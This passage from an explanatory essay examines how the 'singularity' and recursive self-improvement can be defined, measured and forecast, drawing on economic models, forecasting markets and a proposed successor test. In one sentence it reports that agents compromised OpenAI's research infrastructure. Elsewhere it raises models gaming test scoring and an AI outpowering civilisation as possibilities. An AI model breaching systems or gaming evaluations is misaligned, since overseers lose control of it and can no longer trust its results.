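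OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people added no more researchers or computers, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which the paper defines as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

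Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. Acceleration sustains itself if

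s + cd > 1,

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

- s is the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of further improvement.
- c is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities.
- d is the effect of AI capabilities on the pace of improvement.

If the elasticities are constant, the sum equals 1 + e in the earlier equation x′ = kx^(1+e), so the condition is that e is above zero. In traditional industries s is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. If s were 0.4, the loop through AI would have to add more than 0.6 to bring the sum above 1.

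To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, the required gain compounds to a factor of 4.0 and the reported gain to a factor of 2.4.

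The 9 per cent figure is a rough estimate and the return has been rising, so the paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Progress need not slow down now despite the shortfall, because laboratories keep adding staff and computers. The paper estimates that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose that training requires two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their costs add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies

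1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both processes start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then improves only the second, even a millionfold, A cannot exceed 1. The faster matrix multiplication in Gemini's training is a real example of this limit.

The acceleration might also remain narrow. AI systems could become very good at optimising algorithms but improve much less at other economically valuable work. They might then design a long line of better successors while Nordhaus's economic indicators hardly changed.

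### Chips and data centres

Software can copy itself, but AI research also needs computers to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. An AI system doing research could have a thousand new ideas a day and would still have to wait for computers to test them.

Producing those computers takes a lot of human work. Chip design often takes years, though AlphaEvolve has contributed improvements to particular circuits. Manufacturing an advanced chip then takes roughly three months. Robots carry the silicon wafers between machines, but technicians install, adjust and repair the machines. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. Data centres also need builders, electricians and a power supply that may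 take years to arrange.

These constraints rule out independent production for now and set a minimum time for any generation that requires new chips, but they don't prevent machines from designing better software on existing hardware. Economic feedback could help, because more capable AI brings in money that companies can spend on hardware. But it works through factories and power stations, so Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower. Shortages of power or capital may also limit future growth in computing.

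### The readings that systems now meet

The table applies the ranked readings of "technology designs its own successors" to the evidence up to early October 2026.

| Reading | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted design | AlphaEvolve improves parts of Gemini's training and of TPU circuits | Yes |
| Delegated design | The Darwin Gödel Machine redesigns its agent software but not its language model | Only if agent software counts as a whole successor |
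| Independent goals | People write the scoring functions and set research priorities | No |
| Independent production | People build and run the chip factories and data centres | No |
| Sustained improvement | No line has improved for many generations without people | No |

AI systems do not always keep to the goals that people set. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. People could still decide whether this line of AI systems continued. The systems therefore do not yet choose their successors, if the test is whether anyone outside the line can overrule it.

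The entry for delegated design is the hardest to settle. The Darwin Gödel Machine closely resembles the imagined laboratory in which a program proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps what works. Its agents write their own next versions, which then do the designing. If that is enough, technology first met this criterion in 2025, and history continued much as before. Anyone who wants the singularity to be a turning point must therefore also require either that the agents redesign their underlying model or that the improvement continue much further.

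### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the same essay he predicted systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that can do tasks in the real world in 2027, so he did not mean that the future had become impossible to foresee. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, not that it had already done so.

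His claim is mostly about acceleration. He cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He also cited AI tools that helped with AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though this amounts to assisted design. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If so, nothing on the curve distinguishes 2025 from any other year, and the takeoff could equally well have started in 1995.

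Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity", in reply to a software developer who had finished more personal coding projects over the Christmas holiday than in the previous ten years. Musk did not define the term. The developer's remark is about productivity, so it fits the acceleration criterion best, but one person's output is very weak evidence for a change in the whole economy.

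In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is a claim about the successor criterion, and its truth depends on how the term is defined. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most tools in history. Amodei was right in that sense, but such improvement had begun thousands of years earlier. Anthropic, in a June post, reserved the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which had not yet happened, although it might have been approaching.

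In a paper published the same month, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others wrote that an intelligence explosion had not yet occurred. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki also warned of the growing risks of faster progress and hoped that the industry would slow down.

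The paper's claim is compatible with Altman's and with the weaker version of Amodei's. AI systems that speed up human researchers may be the start of an intelligence explosion, or they may bring a large but limited gain in productivity. The evidence from 2026 fits both.

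## Which definition a forecast can use

Nobody can check Musk's claim that the singularity has begun, because he never said what would count as a singularity. A forecast can't be checked either unless the forecaster names the event in advance. The choice of criterion would matter much less if all four criteria described the same event, but writers disagree about whether they do.

### One event or several

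Yudkowsky (2007) argues that his three schools are logically distinct. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter minds exist |
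| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than people will use their intelligence to make still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and superintelligence follows quickly |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, must assume that people can foresee what happens after smarter minds exist, which contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. They must also assume that those minds won't speed up progress, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims also conflict, because predicting a rapid ascent to superintelligence means predicting what smarter minds will do. Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who combined the schools into "Singularity paste".

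Eden came to almost the opposite conclusion. He found that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence, which he takes to be so far beyond human intelligence that IQ scores become meaningless. But part of this agreement is only in the wording. He says "acceleration" covers growth in intelligence, computing per dollar, economic output and energy use, and the "discontinuity" may last a few hours or several decades. Two writers could accept all three features and still date the singularity by different measurements.

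An invented history shows how far apart the criteria can fall.

| Year | Event | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | An AI system designs a complete successor, including its underlying model, to goals that people set. Every two years the newest system does the same, with the same small gain. | Successor |
| 2037 | Cheap robots spread, and the time the world economy takes to double falls from 20 years to five. | Acceleration |
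| 2042 | A war redraws the map. Forecasts that experts sealed in 2026, fairly accurate until then, become no better than guesses. | Prediction |
| 2055 | Biologists raise people who far surpass every other person, AI system and research institute at intellectual work. | Superintelligence |

An intelligence explosion never happens in this history, because the generations of AI don't get shorter or bring larger gains. Eden's three features first appear together in 2055, if the boom or the war counts as the discontinuity. If superintelligence itself has to cause the discontinuity, and life in 2056 is much like life in 2054, his definition gives no date.

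Yudkowsky's core claims give some reason to doubt that real events would be so spread out. Machines that design their successors might well speed up the economy and lead to superhuman minds. If all four events fell within 18 months, a forecaster could use any of the criteria and be wrong by at most 18 months. Eden's combined definition is safe only if the events fall that close together, so it depends on a forecast, as John Smart's does.

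### What forecasters ask instead

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report* with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it has no definition. Benaich usually grades himself strictly, requiring a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Of the previous year's ten predictions, he marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It is hard to see how he could grade "AGI 2027" the same way.

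Other forecasters state their conditions first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could take over every occupation. In a separate question about an intelligence explosion, the survey asks how likely it is that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

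The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). According to Lee's summary, its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform an expert in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

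The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject, each with four conditions that a single, unified system must meet. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets the easier ones:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize
- score 90 per cent on a test of ambiguous sentences
- match the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
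- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question, on "general AI", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questions and assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. The system must also average 90 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these conditions.

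Anyone can write a question on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. Its *How many years until the singularity?* is among the few questions that keep the word "singularity". The question ends when "a recursively self-improving AI outpowers the combined might of human civilization". Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has two main conditions. Within some five-year period, better software must make AI at least a hundred times more capable for the same hardware cost, and AI must come to do most of the thinking in AI research.

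The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" that could take over AI research will arrive. The AI commentator Zvi describes the group's forecasts of November 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecast | Condition in brief | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50 per cent by 2047 |
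| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at most non-physical work | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General" AI | Median November 2030 |
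| Manifold, December 2025 | AI outpowers civilisation | Expected around the end of 2045 |
| Manifold, February 2026 | Software intelligence explosion | 66 per cent by 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### Why the dates differ

In a single survey, researchers forecast that machines could do every task by 2047 but could not take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Researchers seem to imagine something quite different when they read "occupation" instead of "task", and the wording matters more here than any disagreement about AI.

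The Metaculus medians also imply an odd order of events. In a third question, forecasters expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the first "general" AI. Medians from different groups don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the third question. Still, the order makes some sense if forecasters expect the model Ferrari task to delay "general" AI.

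The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look closer to the others than they are, because they are conditional on most of its panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert on the panel gave that an 80 per cent chance. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only about 40 per cent, and the unconditional median would be later than 2050.

Forecasts that use the same definition can still differ because of who answers and when. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes 33 superforecasters who used Metaculus's definition in 2022 and gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. Metaculus users now give a 50 per cent chance by November 2030. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

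New evidence can also change a forecast date quickly while the definition stays the same. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi put the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The two had read the same report and used the same term but still disagreed, though by much less than 69 years.

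### How the questions go wrong

A system can meet a forecast question's condition without bringing about the event the condition stands for. Metaculus's easier question originally asked about "artificial general intelligence", but the site later renamed it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The harder question may have the same weakness. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settled it would not deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator will decide by asking whether anything fundamental prevents the system from, say, running a company or developing medicines. With only seven traders, the figure is very weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* has a much worse version of the problem. One of its questions asks whether a model will pass a certain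 score for creative writing before 2027, which could happen even if nothing else changed that year.

A definition can also fail in the opposite way, if the event arrives before the definition's condition is met. Metaculus's harder question would stay open if an AI system took over all the research at a leading laboratory but no robot could yet fit the wheels on a model car. 80,000 Hours makes this objection and also calls the definition too lax, because it requires neither long projects nor original scientific insight.

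Manifold's singularity market might never be closed if a singularity happens, because an AI that had become more powerful than civilisation might leave nobody able or willing to close it. Its creator promised only to "try my best to close it". Traders who expected this problem would have little reason to bet on an early date. The market also runs from one to 100 years, so it has no separate answer for "never".

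Other questions give the judge contradictory instructions. Manifold's software intelligence explosion requires a hundredfold gain in five years. The 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues cite equals about 108-fold in five years, so recent progress would roughly meet the condition. But the market also excludes periods in which algorithms improved only at historical rates, so the same figures could support either answer. Manifold's *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* avoids this problem by requiring that doubling times shrink and that exponential curves clearly underpredict the results. It is a better test of the acceleration criterion, although random shocks can hide the difference between exponential and superexponential growth.

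Judges also have to decide how much human help to allow. The suggested threshold in the software explosion market is for AI to supply "50–80%" of the effective brainpower in research. If that share rose by ten percentage points a year, AI would reach the top of the range three years after the bottom. There is also no agreed way to measure the share, as the laboratories' differing figures for automation showed.

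METR's study of Anthropic shows how difficult this judgement is even with inside access. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics thought the real driver was fast-growing spending on computers. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which commissioned the study, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that it might help competitors.

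### A version that someone could check

The successor criterion might work better as a test that a laboratory runs on purpose. One version would be that an AI system designs and trains a new model, which designs and trains the next, and so on for five generations, under these rules:

- Beforehand, people set the goal and provide tools, data and an equal computing budget for every generation.
- Once the run begins, people may watch it or stop it, but they may not suggest, choose or repair anything.
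- Every model does better than the one before on research tasks that outside examiners have kept secret.
- The fifth model also beats the best one from a comparison run, in which the original system does all the designing with the same total budget.

The comparison run comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which would fail this test because its language model never changed. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a newer system, A-Evolve-Training, that modestly improved a language model over four rounds. It would qualify only if each improved model had taken over the work of improvement and the system had completed a fifth round.

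Five generations is an arbitrary number, and a few tiny gains followed by a plateau would pass, as with Grout's printer. The examiners could require each model to match its predecessor's results with half the computing, which would make the total gain over five generations 32-fold. That would exclude trivial gains, but someone would still have to choose the figure, and a 32-fold gain might not change much outside the laboratory.

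The ban on help creates a worse problem. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up ambitious ideas too soon. A researcher who spent ten seconds telling a system to try again might save it months of wasted work. Limiting the hours of help would therefore still allow the help that matters most. But banning help altogether would disqualify a laboratory where AI did nearly everything and a person gave one piece of advice a week, even though such a laboratory might transform the world. Companies would have little reason to give up useful advice to meet a definition, and a law might forbid them to. Ball himself supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

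Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, would probably reject the rule about equal budgets. He told Live Science that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Including hardware would make the test stronger evidence of independence, but it would delay the result for years while people or machines built new factories. Fixed hardware is the better choice for a test of design, provided nobody treats the result as evidence of independence.

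A model might also exploit weaknesses in the scoring of the secret tasks instead of becoming a better researcher, so the examiners would need new, equally difficult tasks for every generation. They would also need permission to publish their findings. The test covers only AI models, so people who edited their own genomes could meet the successor criterion without being tested.

### Whether to drop the word

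Most of these forecasts don't use the word "singularity", which is some evidence that it isn't needed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* offers precise substitutes: a software explosion needs only better software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs improvements in chip production as well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, gives a probability of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. People could disagree about what a year of progress means, but they would still be discussing the same claim.

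The word "singularity" also has unhelpful associations. Yudkowsky complains of a "dreaded fourth meaning", in which the singularity is an unspecified disaster that nerds believe in as a religion. Eden blames films about robot uprisings for a similar confusion, since critics often attack the films' plots instead of the arguments.

Narrower terms can become vague too. "Recursive self-improvement" was supposed to be a narrower term, yet Hyperdimensional now has to distinguish weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from a strong kind. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is. In the five-generation test, the self is the line of models, but someone who looked at how AI companies work might say it is the company. Replacing a term with a narrower one therefore helps only if people also keep stating the condition.

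The best reason to keep the term "singularity" is that the narrower terms don't cover whether several events belong to one turning point. Someone could forecast all four events in the invented history correctly and still have no opinion on that. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vinge's scenario into three steps: people build machines as intelligent as themselves, those machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and the world changes beyond recognition. A person who gave the first step a probability of 80 per cent, and each later step 50 per cent if the one before it happened, would give the whole sequence 20 per cent, which none of the three separate figures expresses.

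Zvi makes a related case for vague turning points. He writes that it is useful to think of a point at which recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop and progress speeding up, even though it will not begin at an exact moment. Such a point is precise enough for deciding when to worry but not for settling a bet, so anyone who asks when the singularity will come still needs to specify a condition that a stranger could check.
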